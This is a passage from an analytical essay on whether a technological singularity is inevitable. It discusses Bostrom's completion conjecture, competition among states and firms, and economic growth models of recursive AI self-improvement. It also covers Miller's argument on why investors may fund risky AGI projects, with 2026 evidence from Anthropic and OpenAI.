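The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a version that does not depend on curves or dates. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. The idea resembles searching a very large house, where people who look everywhere and never stop will find whatever is there.

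Physics determines which capabilities are on the list. The prediction that people will obtain them also depends on development not ceasing, which could mean development in general or development of the technology in question. Imagine a civilisation that pursues medicine, physics and engineering for ten thousand years but never builds a superintelligence because it doesn't want one. If the condition is about development in general, this civilisation is a counterexample, since it never stopped developing technology and still left something possible unbuilt. If the condition applies to each technology separately, the civilisation has simply stopped developing one of them and is not a counterexample, but the conjecture then amounts to little more than the claim that people who never give up will succeed.

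On either reading, the conjecture gives no reason to think that people will keep trying. The condition leaves room for human will, much as the phrase "absent defeaters" does in Chalmers's argument. Someone who thinks humanity could decide against superintelligence can consistently accept the narrower reading and needs to reject only the broader one.

The decision would have to be permanent, though. A century-long pause would only postpone the result, because "eventually" has no deadline. For the same reason, the conjecture is almost impossible to refute by observation, since a defender can say of any missing capability that people haven't obtained it yet.

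Bostrom is more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil about where technology is heading. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), one of the works in which he proposed the conjecture, that what he called posthumanity would arrive only if current trends in technology continue indefinitely and superintelligence is feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed.

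The conjecture also leaves open the order in which people develop technologies. A society that expected to build superintelligence eventually could still spend a few generations learning to control it first, if its rivals gave it time.

### Societies that refuse and societies that copy

Competition between rivals may keep technological development from stopping. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed such a mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. He offers it as a foundation for technological determinism, a family of views on which technology develops with some independence from human choices and shapes society.

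Suppose one of several neighbouring societies adopts a weapon or manufacturing method that makes it more powerful. The others can copy it or risk poverty, dependence or conquest. After this has happened many times, most of the societies that remain independent are ones that adopted powerful technologies, whether or not they wanted to. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access. Within a few decades, Japan had railways and a modern navy.

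This process requires only that societies wish to survive, and it can produce a world that nobody wants. Better motives would therefore make it harder to stop than Kurzweil's economic imperative, which would weaken if customers and investors lost interest in more intelligent machines. A nation of altruists would still have to choose between copying its neighbours and falling behind them, unless the neighbours had become altruists too.

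Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They also argue that leaders are more willing to speed up adoption when states compete more intensely, and that the intensity of this competition depends on the structure of the international system. If they are right, the pressure that Dafoe describes varies in strength, and a more peaceful world would adopt new technology less urgently even if its people wanted the same things as before.

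Milner and Solstad also observe that states overwhelmingly rely on technology from abroad. Dafoe's mechanism therefore better explains why inventions spread than why anyone makes them. A singularity requires someone to take each step for the first time. Fear of coming second could motivate them, but then the cause is leaders' expectations, which may be wrong.

Dafoe's claim is mainly about history. A society that refused a powerful technology and stayed independent and prosperous for generations, with strong rivals close by, would be evidence against it. One such society wouldn't refute it, because selection allows for exceptions. A more serious limit is that selection works through repetition. Armies without guns lost to armies with guns many times, and the survivors learned from it. A singularity would happen once, and if it ruined every society, including the one that reached it first,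 nobody would be left to learn that refusing was the better strategy.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, rejects talk of inevitability altogether. He takes a social constructivist view, on which people make technologies for purposes they already have, within existing relations of power. He thinks optimists and pessimists about AI both wrongly describe it as a force that evolves by itself, which draws attention away from the companies that decided to build it and the executives who expect to gain from it.

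Davis thinks those executives want general AI partly because it would help make the corporation the final authority over social life, beyond the reach of democratic government. He also attributes the project to a wish to escape death, and notes that the head of Google's investment arm founded a company in 2013 with the mission of "solving" it. People first expected machines to match human intelligence in the 1960s, and have moved the date whenever it came close. Davis scornfully compares the forecasters to Harold Camping, a preacher who predicted that the world would end in May 2011 and, when it didn't, recalculated and chose October.

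Parts of Davis's argument are now out of date. He wrote that AI systems needed humans to operate them and could not help automate their own design, but their developers say the systems now do a good deal of AI research with little supervision. His evidence about motives is also thin, since we can learn little about the thousands of engineers and investors also involved from a few billionaires' investments in longevity.

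His main point doesn't depend on either claim, but it is less damaging to the self-interest argument than it seems. Davis and Kurzweil both think that companies build more intelligent machines because they expect to gain. They disagree about whether anybody could stop those companies. The fact that executives make choices doesn't settle that, because if Kurzweil's competitors had chosen to stop improving their speech recognition, customers would have bought someone else's.

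Although companies are replaceable, governments can rewrite the rules they work under. Davis draws on Joshua Barkan, who stresses that companies owe their legal form and many of their powers to the state. An advance that happens by default under one set of rules may not under another.

Dafoe suggests that constructivists and determinists may both be right, at different scales. Studying one company over five years will show managers arguing about what to build, while studying every state over five centuries may show the same technologies spreading almost everywhere, whatever the managers decided. The singularity is hard to classify this way because it would be a change on the largest scale that might depend on what a few companies did in a few years.

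### When belief creates the default

Chalmers distinguished two processes that could produce a singularity, an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed. Fisher and Severini want to add a "competition explosion", in which people will do anything to be first because the prize is so large. They trace this idea to Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge had declared the singularity inevitable ten years earlier, but he did not give competition as a reason.

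The belief that superintelligence is inevitable sustains this kind of competition. Someone who thinks a rival will build it anyway has little reason to hold back, because restraint would only mean coming second. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

Fisher and Severini give examples of the belief that technology advances by default. Sam Altman, for instance, wrote in 2021 of a future that was unimaginably great and "unstoppable". But Fisher and Severini don't measure the belief's effects, such as how much less Altman's company or its rivals would have built if they had been less sure. Surveys of experts may also make the belief look more widespread than it is. Bostrom relied on such surveys when he estimated how soon human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that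 only 31 per cent of the people asked had responded, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who already took the idea seriously were presumably more likely to attend and to reply.

Moore's law may be an older example. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 24 months. Kurzweil took this to be one instance of a deeper law, but he also quoted Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". If Isaac was right, chipmakers kept to the schedule partly because each expected the others to keep to it. But expectations alone couldn't have produced sixty years of smaller transistors, because each new chip also had to be physically possible and customers had to want it.

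A default that people bring about by believing in it is still a default, because it needs no special effort. In a bank run, for example, depositors believe that a sound bank is about to fail, so each has good reason to withdraw money before the others do. The withdrawals make the bank fail, although nobody wanted that or worked for it. If the same depositors, equally self-interested, had believed that the bank was safe, they would have left their money there and the bank would have survived. Collapse and survival are both defaults, and which one happens depends on what people expect of one another.

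Such a default is therefore not inevitable, and people could avoid it without any change of motive, but they would need a reason to expect restraint from others. One developer who stopped believing in inevitability would make little difference, just as one calm depositor does little to prevent a bank run. Governments guarantee deposits, which gives each depositor a reason not to withdraw their savings even if others do. Developers would need something comparable, such as inspections that would reveal a rival's secret project early enough for them to respond.

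The advance towards a singularity is self-fulfilling in this way only to the extent that developers would hold back if they were certain that no rival would go further. Kurzweil's company would probably have kept improving its software even then, though perhaps more slowly, because customers paid more for better versions. Better information about rivals wouldn't prevent steps like that. But if developers considered a step dangerous and took it only because they expected someone else to, a credible assurance that nobody else would take it might be enough to stop them.

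## Whether investment for profit can produce runaway growth

Most people who fund AI want a return on their money, and few are trying to cause a singularity. Economists' growth models can help show whether the desire for a return is enough to cause one. People in these models save part of their income, invest it for gain and pay for research when it is profitable. Some versions settle into steady growth, while others produce runaway growth that nobody in the model wanted.

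### The equation for ideas

The standard equation for the growth of knowledge comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how discoveries increase with effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the discoveries. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if past discoveries make the next ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones.

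If φ is below 1, steady growth in knowledge requires steady growth in research effort, and knowledge grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as effort. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, for example, an economy that adds 1 per cent more researchers every year gets 2 per cent more knowledge every year. If it runs out of people to hire, growth in knowledge gradually slows towards zero, however much investors are willing to pay.

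Automation could remove this limit, because investors can buy more computers when they can't hire more people. Suppose machines do the research, and their total effort grows in proportion to A. The right-hand side of the equation then becomes a constant times A^(φ + λ). Growth slows if φ + λ is below 1, is steady if it equals 1, and explodes if it is above 1.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The growth of knowledge therefore doesn't produce runaway growth by itself, and any runaway growth has to come from machines that do research. If φ were below zero, such machines would not produce runaway growth even with a λ of 1.

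The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and grows at 0.1 × A^(φ + λ) a year.

| Years | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

All three cases start with growth of 10 per cent a year. In the last column, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², and the yearly growth rate is 2 divided by the number of years left until year 20. Growth is 20 per cent a year at year 10 and 200 per cent a year at year 19.

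In the explosive case, A quadruples whenever half of the remaining time passes, which no real quantity can keep doing. With one day left, knowledge would have to quadruple in the next twelve hours and again in the six hours after that, which is too fast for anyone to run an experiment or build a computer. The equation also treats λ and φ as constants, but some shortage would change them long before the last day.

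*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) defends such models by interpreting the infinite value as the point where growth shifts to a different pattern. World population, for example, followed this kind of explosive curve until about 1970, when growth began to slow because families were having fewer children. The equation can provide a rough estimate of when the pattern must change, but not what will change or how high A will be by then.

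In Kendiukhov's own model, human engineers improve AI at a steady exponential rate until it is as intelligent as they are, and then AI takes over the engineering. If computing power doubles every 18 months and people start out 100 times ahead, machines catch up in about ten years and reach infinite intelligence a little over two years later. He offers these figures only as an illustration, since they treat processor speed as intelligence. He also shows that the result is sensitive to how the growth rate depends on the engineer's intelligence. If the rate depends on the logarithm of that intelligence, AI never becomes infinitely intelligent, although its intelligence still grows faster than exponentially, as in Kurzweil's law.

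### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked at production rather than research. He observed that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53 per cent a year since 1940, but that this did not necessarily affect growth in the wider economy. Producers also need labour, energy and materials, and consumers need things that computing can't supply, such as food.

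The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between information capital (such as computers and software) and other inputs is above 1, producers respond to cheaper computers by using so many more of them that computers take a growing share of total costs. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and further improvements in computers eventually stop mattering. Nordhaus illustrates the extreme case with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none, as in a drone, raises it without limit.

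The people in Nordhaus's model save a constant share s of output Y and invest it in capital K, whose productivity improves at a steady rate h. If the elasticity is above 1, capital ends up doing nearly all the work, and the growth rate of output approaches

h + s × Y/K

As output per unit of capital (Y/K) rises, so does the growth rate. Savers turn part of the extra output into more capital, and the process continues. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a Type I explosion, in which growth is always finite.

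Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrank towards zero, but by year 80 their wages were growing by 200 per cent a year. Most people in such an economy would have little reason to complain about their pay.

He first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling fast. Such a shift could speed up growth but couldn't cause a singularity by itself. Data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 showed a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production in the United States, mostly with data up to 2014 or 2015.

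| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
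| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | The share is rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity surges in other industries, which would reveal gains that official figures for information technology miss | There is no broad surge | Negative |

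Nordhaus counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* uses a similar threshold of 20 to 30 per cent for the world economy, roughly ten times the present rate. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same share. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

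These projections extend slow trends in a straight line, whereas growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates. They would be a poor guide if a new technology suddenly made it easier to replace labour. In the paper published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, Nordhaus (2021) called the conclusion tentative and offered the tests as early warning signs.

More recent evidence still seems to show little gain in productivity from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Even if they are right about the whole economy, AI could already be speeding up research at the few companies that build it, and this would barely show in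 national statistics at first.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

An elasticity below 1 means that some inputs are hard to do without. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to the tasks that make up an economy. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that only people can do. In their model, an economy can automate a fixed fraction of its remaining tasks every year forever and still grow at a steady rate. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

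The same thing can happen within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. The first tenfold improvement in that process makes training as a whole 82 per cent more efficient. The next tenfold improvement adds 9 per cent, and the one after that less than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". Researchers who measured progress during the first improvement might think an explosion had begun.

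Cunningham and colleagues expect that the shortages of computing power and data on Chan and colleagues' list could hold up AI research in this way. They also note that people may still have to judge which ideas are worth trying, and that some new methods may work well only in larger training runs, so better algorithms would help little without more computing power.

A task is a bottleneck only while machines can't do it. Nordhaus thought that for a singularity, AI would have to take on all human activities, including nursing, reading bedtime stories and selecting presidential candidates. But he also pointed out that a superintelligent machine would take over automating tasks, and might automate them faster than people could invent new ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which producing more goods also yields more data, which makes machines better at each task. Data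 or investment alone can produce only finite growth, but together they can make output infinite in finite time. This can happen even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because machines eventually become good enough to replace people within each task.

Physical limits are further away than they may seem, at least for computing. Nordhaus calculated that a desktop computer needs about ten trillion times less power than the ENIAC, a 1940s computer, to do the same computation. The energy needed to grow food or move goods has fallen far less.

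### AI research by AI in 2026

Anthropic has published the shares of AI-written code and lightly supervised work. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more measures of AI's part in research from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

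OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of these systems rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. These figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster research is going. An engineer who produces eight times as much code probably doesn't make eight times as many discoveries.

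METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure discoveries more directly using a public contest in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, which cost about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

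*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI systems to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. An AI system's first results may be impressive, but progress slows once the easy improvements are gone, unless a later system can make harder ones.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

The most direct attempt to put the evidence together is the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists whose lead author works at METR. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. For this to happen, three numbers multiplied together must come to more than 1:

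- the return to research, which is the same λ/(1 − φ) as before
- the percentage increase in research effort when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
- the percentage increase in AI's capability when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient

If research effort grows in proportion to A, as in the earlier equation, the last two multiply to 1, and the condition is again that φ + λ exceeds 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold each year. A threefold improvement in algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to raise research effort enough to produce the next threefold improvement. They calculate that this requires about 15 per cent more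 research effort for every point.

They estimate that each point has recently added at most about 9 per cent to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is equivalent to about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would be more than nine times as productive.

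The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains. If the true figure were twofold, each point would have added only about 4 per cent. Research depends on computing power as well as engineers' work, which lowers the figure further.

But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. If the first eight points had each added 3 per cent, the last eight would have had to add about 15 per cent each to reach a factor of four, and the latest models would already be at the threshold.

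The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the process would already be strong enough. But if research effort has lately grown twice as fast as they assume, without producing faster progress, the threshold is about 30 per cent. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of these researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

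An acceleration might also run into what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Algorithms are easy to test automatically, so AI might become extremely good at improving them without getting much better at running a company or caring for patients.

### Profit as part of the loop

The calculation leaves out the process that matters most to the self-interest argument, in which a more capable model brings in more revenue or investment, which the developer spends on chips and data to build a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this process could produce a lasting acceleration even if AI did no research. That would happen if a 1 per cent increase in capability brought in enough additional money to pay for a further increase of more than 1 per cent.

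They haven't yet estimated whether it does, and they expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the research loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But developers still pay for much of this with investors' money rather than revenue, so for now the growth depends partly on investors' expectations.

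Investment also can't keep growing at this pace unless AI makes the whole economy grow at an extraordinary rate. An industry that spent 1 per cent of national output and tripled its spending every year would need 81 per cent of that output after four years and more than all of it after five.

### What could stop growth in these models

In the models, the same self-interested people could produce a singularity, a growth spurt that fades after a few years, or ordinary growth, depending on which plausible numbers are used. The evidence suggests that no explosion is already under way in the economy as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether one could begin in AI research within a few years. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median forecaster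 with a strong record gave it an 8 per cent chance.

Growth slows in these models because ideas get harder to find, some tasks resist automation, or people run out of chips, data or money. None of the models has growth slowing because somebody decides that the next step is too dangerous. Even a general loss of interest in getting richer would do little to slow growth in Nordhaus's version. Once capital accounts for nearly all production, halving the share of income that people save would delay any given growth rate by only about seven years, the time it takes for capital to become twice as productive. Saving nothing would prevent the explosion, but saving any constant positive share would eventually produce it.

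Nordhaus's result depends on technology continuing to improve whatever people do, but people might refuse to pay for the research or to let others carry it out. Cunningham and colleagues discuss such resistance but do not include it in their equations. They report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

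## Why investors may fund a project that could destroy them

Economists' growth models leave out the risk that a project will kill the people who fund it, but investors in AI face that risk. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, the economist James Miller argued that self-interest may not make these investors cautious. He concluded that a company might even find it easier to raise money if its failure would destroy everyone than if it would only bankrupt the company.

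### Three outcomes

Miller imagined a company trying to build human-level AI. It may fail and lose its investors' money, or it may succeed and make them rich. The third possibility, which he called "foom", is an intelligence explosion that destroys the value of money. Money would be worthless if everyone were dead, but also if nothing were scarce any more, or if whoever was in charge shared out wealth without regard to who had owned it before.

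An investor compares shares in the company running the project with a safe asset, such as a government bond. The shares do better if the company succeeds, and the bond does better if it fails. If money becomes worthless, both pay nothing. That outcome doesn't favor either choice, so the investor can ignore it. Share prices therefore reflect returns only in outcomes where money keeps its value.

Suppose Plan A has a 10 per cent chance of returning twenty times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 0.1 × 20, or twice the investment. Plan B has the same 10 per cent chance of a twentyfold return but otherwise ends the economy, so it returns twentyfold in every case where money still matters. A selfish investor would prefer an investment that reliably tripled their money to Plan A, but would much prefer Plan B to either, even though Plan B is no more likely than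 Plan A to make them rich and will probably ruin everyone.

Miller's own figures are more extreme. One of his plans has equal chances of failure and riches, with no risk of foom. The other has a 1 per cent chance of failure, a 1 per cent chance of riches and a 98 per cent chance of foom. His investor likes them equally because the choice between shares and the bond matters only if there is no foom, and under both plans the shares do better in half of those cases. In MIRI's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he compared this to betting everything you own that an asteroid will miss the Earth, because if you lose, nobody is left to collect.

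Miller also thought that the need for funds could discourage safe designs. Suppose a company expects to reach a point where it can either sell its system or let the system improve itself without limit. If the system is designed to stay benevolent, unlimited self-improvement leads to a utopia without money. The owners would presumably choose utopia, and investors would enjoy it whether or not they had bought shares, so they have no reason to buy any. But if self-improvement would kill everybody, investors can trust the company to sell the system instead. A company that wants their money therefore has a reason to avoid the benevolent design, which makes an accidental intelligence explosion more dangerous.

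Anthropic provides some evidence against this last prediction. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety, and it has had no trouble raising money. But customers pay for a system that behaves well at work, which may have little to do with how it would behave after an intelligence explosion.

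### The difference one investor makes

Even a selfish investor would rather that nobody carried out Plan B. But Miller argues that each investor can decide only whether to invest his own money, and for most investors that choice makes almost no difference to the danger they face.

In the MIRI interview, Miller imagined a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps also a monster that would destroy civilisation if the miners woke it. The promoter tells each potential backer that if they refuse, he will get the money from someone else, perhaps someone who doesn't believe in the monster. Even if this mine never opened, somebody else would eventually dig there. The backer faces the danger whether or not he invests, so he might as well have a share of the profit.

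Suppose someone with $100,000 is considering investing $5,000 in Plan B, which will go ahead whether or not he does. There is a 10 per cent chance that money will still be worth something afterwards. In that case he will have $100,000 if he stayed out and $195,000 if he invested. Counting ruin as zero, his expected wealth is $10,000 if he stays out and $19,500 if he invests.

Multiplied by a million, his figures describe an investor with $100 billion who is considering putting $5 billion into Plan B, which can't go ahead unless he or somebody else provides that money. His expected wealth is $19.5 billion if he invests. If he doesn't, it depends on whether others would invest in his place.

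| Chance that others pay if he doesn't | Expected wealth if he stays out | Expected wealth if he invests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 90% | $19 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 50% | $55 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 0% | $100 billion | $19.5 billion |

A large funder gains by investing only if he is at least 89 per cent sure that others would pay if he didn't. This figure includes only money, so someone who also wants to avoid dying would have to be even surer. But a large funder who believes others are waiting to replace him will reason the same way as the small investor.

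Miller treats a small investor's influence as zero. If a company's prospects make a share worth $20, a small investor's purchase may briefly raise the price, but other people will sell until it returns to $20. He concedes that his results would matter less if investors cared about even a tiny chance of affecting the outcome. He doubts that they do, because most people who expect a singularity and think donations could help it go well, including him, still spend money on holidays and candy.

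Less selfish investors might behave differently. Suppose a $5,000 investment had a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether Plan B went ahead. It would add less than one in a million to the investor's own risk of death, which he could easily ignore, but about 7,200 expected deaths across eight billion people. An altruist would refuse to invest, so motives matter a great deal when an investor's influence is small but real. If another buyer would always take the shares, though, refusing would save nobody. Many people would have to refuse at once to make the project harder to fund.

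### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, whose comment follows Miller's chapter, accepted the logic but thought the assumptions extreme. Miller assumes that a single company develops a whole system in one go and remakes the world overnight, before anyone can react. Hanson instead expected an industry in which each company competes with several others to make one small part of the product, and each innovation improves that part only slightly.

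Hanson also pointed out that privately held companies are more likely to take on ambitious, risky projects. Such companies made 54.5 per cent of American business investment in 2007, and a controlling shareholder managed 83.2 per cent of them. These shareholders decide whether a project happens, so Hanson expected them to consider the cases in which money becomes worthless.

Miller agreed that his analysis is worthless to anyone who gives an intelligence explosion a low enough probability. He thought there was a significant chance that a human-level system could rewrite its own code and become vastly more intelligent within days. But he admitted that this would break sharply with the history of technology, which supports Hanson.

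The speed of the change may matter less than either Hanson or Miller suggests. In the industry Hanson describes, investors could collect profits for years before anything went wrong, and each company would add only a little to the danger. Miller's point about replaceable investors would then apply to companies too. But a slower change would give governments and the public time to notice the danger and respond.

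Hanson's point about controlling owners is harder to apply in 2026, because some developers sell shares to the public but leave control with a few people. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so the investors who bought its shares in November can't outvote them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei, one of the founders, as promising on the day trading began that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe.

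This is the kind of decision Hanson hoped a controlling owner would make. But the owner of one company is in the same position as the $5 billion investor if he believes rivals would carry on without him. The blogger thezvi closely read the document in which Anthropic described itself to investors and concluded, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will not slow down on its own. Anthropic plans to use its systems to build better ones, and expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

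OpenAI is still private. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company was putting safety first. But OpenAI still has to satisfy investors, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* describes growing pressure to improve its finances before a possible listing in 2027.

### What interest rates reveal

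Investors might be funding AI because they ignore the danger, as Miller's do, or because they don't believe in it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) proposes using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to find out what markets expect. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In either case, borrowers would have to pay more to attract lenders, and real interest rates would rise.

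A textbook approximation shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + θg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1, expected growth is 2 per cent and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If people instead expect 20 per cent growth, the rate is 21 per cent. If they expect 2 per cent growth but a 10 per cent chance of extinction every year, it is 13 per cent.

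Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Their reasoning is consistent with Miller's. His investor ignores extinction and their saver doesn't because the two face different choices. The investor is choosing between a share and a bond, which would both be worthless after the end of the world. The saver is choosing between investing and spending, and could enjoy a holiday before the world ends. Fear of extinction should therefore raise the return that people demand on every investment, without making AI shares less attractive than the rest. Low interest rates suggest that most investors in 2023 didn't expect a singularity, rather than that they expected one and didn't care.

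Whether low interest rates show that people don't expect transformative AI depends on what they think they could buy later. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect to own three times as many shirts have little reason to save, but they would have a strong reason if they expected a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040. If enough people saved for that kind of purchase, interest rates could stay low even though everybody expected a transformation.

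Investors' decisions also depend on whether property survives. Miller assumes that past investments become worthless, while Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people compete to be rich by then. In his model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it.

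The evidence from 2023 also predates most of the current spending on AI. A rise in interest rates since then wouldn't prove that investors had changed their minds, because heavy borrowing by governments or to build data centres can also raise rates.

### Who is paying in 2026

AI developers have promised to spend far more than they earn. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion.

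These are bets on rapid growth, and they make caution more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion whether or not it uses the computers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of the company's costs are fixed while its revenue depends on customer usage, so slow growth could lead to default. A developer that stopped work because a system looked dangerous would still have to pay these bills, so signing such contracts strengthens a company's incentive to continue, even if its motives stay the same.

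Anthropic's listing also shows how easily one investor can replace another. Anyone who declined to buy for fear of the consequences almost certainly made no difference, because demand was high enough for the company to increase the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and price them above the range it had announced. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for members of the public.

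A few funders are much larger. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, and a group including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Other investors could probably have supplied the money, but these companies' chips and data centres would be harder to replace. Anthropic told investors that its dependence on chip manufacturing in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, is a significant weakness. The companies best placed to delay the work therefore profit from it as both suppliers and owners.

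Investors do sometimes hold back. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, attributes a recent weakening of AI shares to worries about capital spending, demand and returns. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it had wanted. The worries Moran describes are about losing money while other investments keep their value, the kind of loss that Miller's investor takes seriously.

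### Warning the buyers

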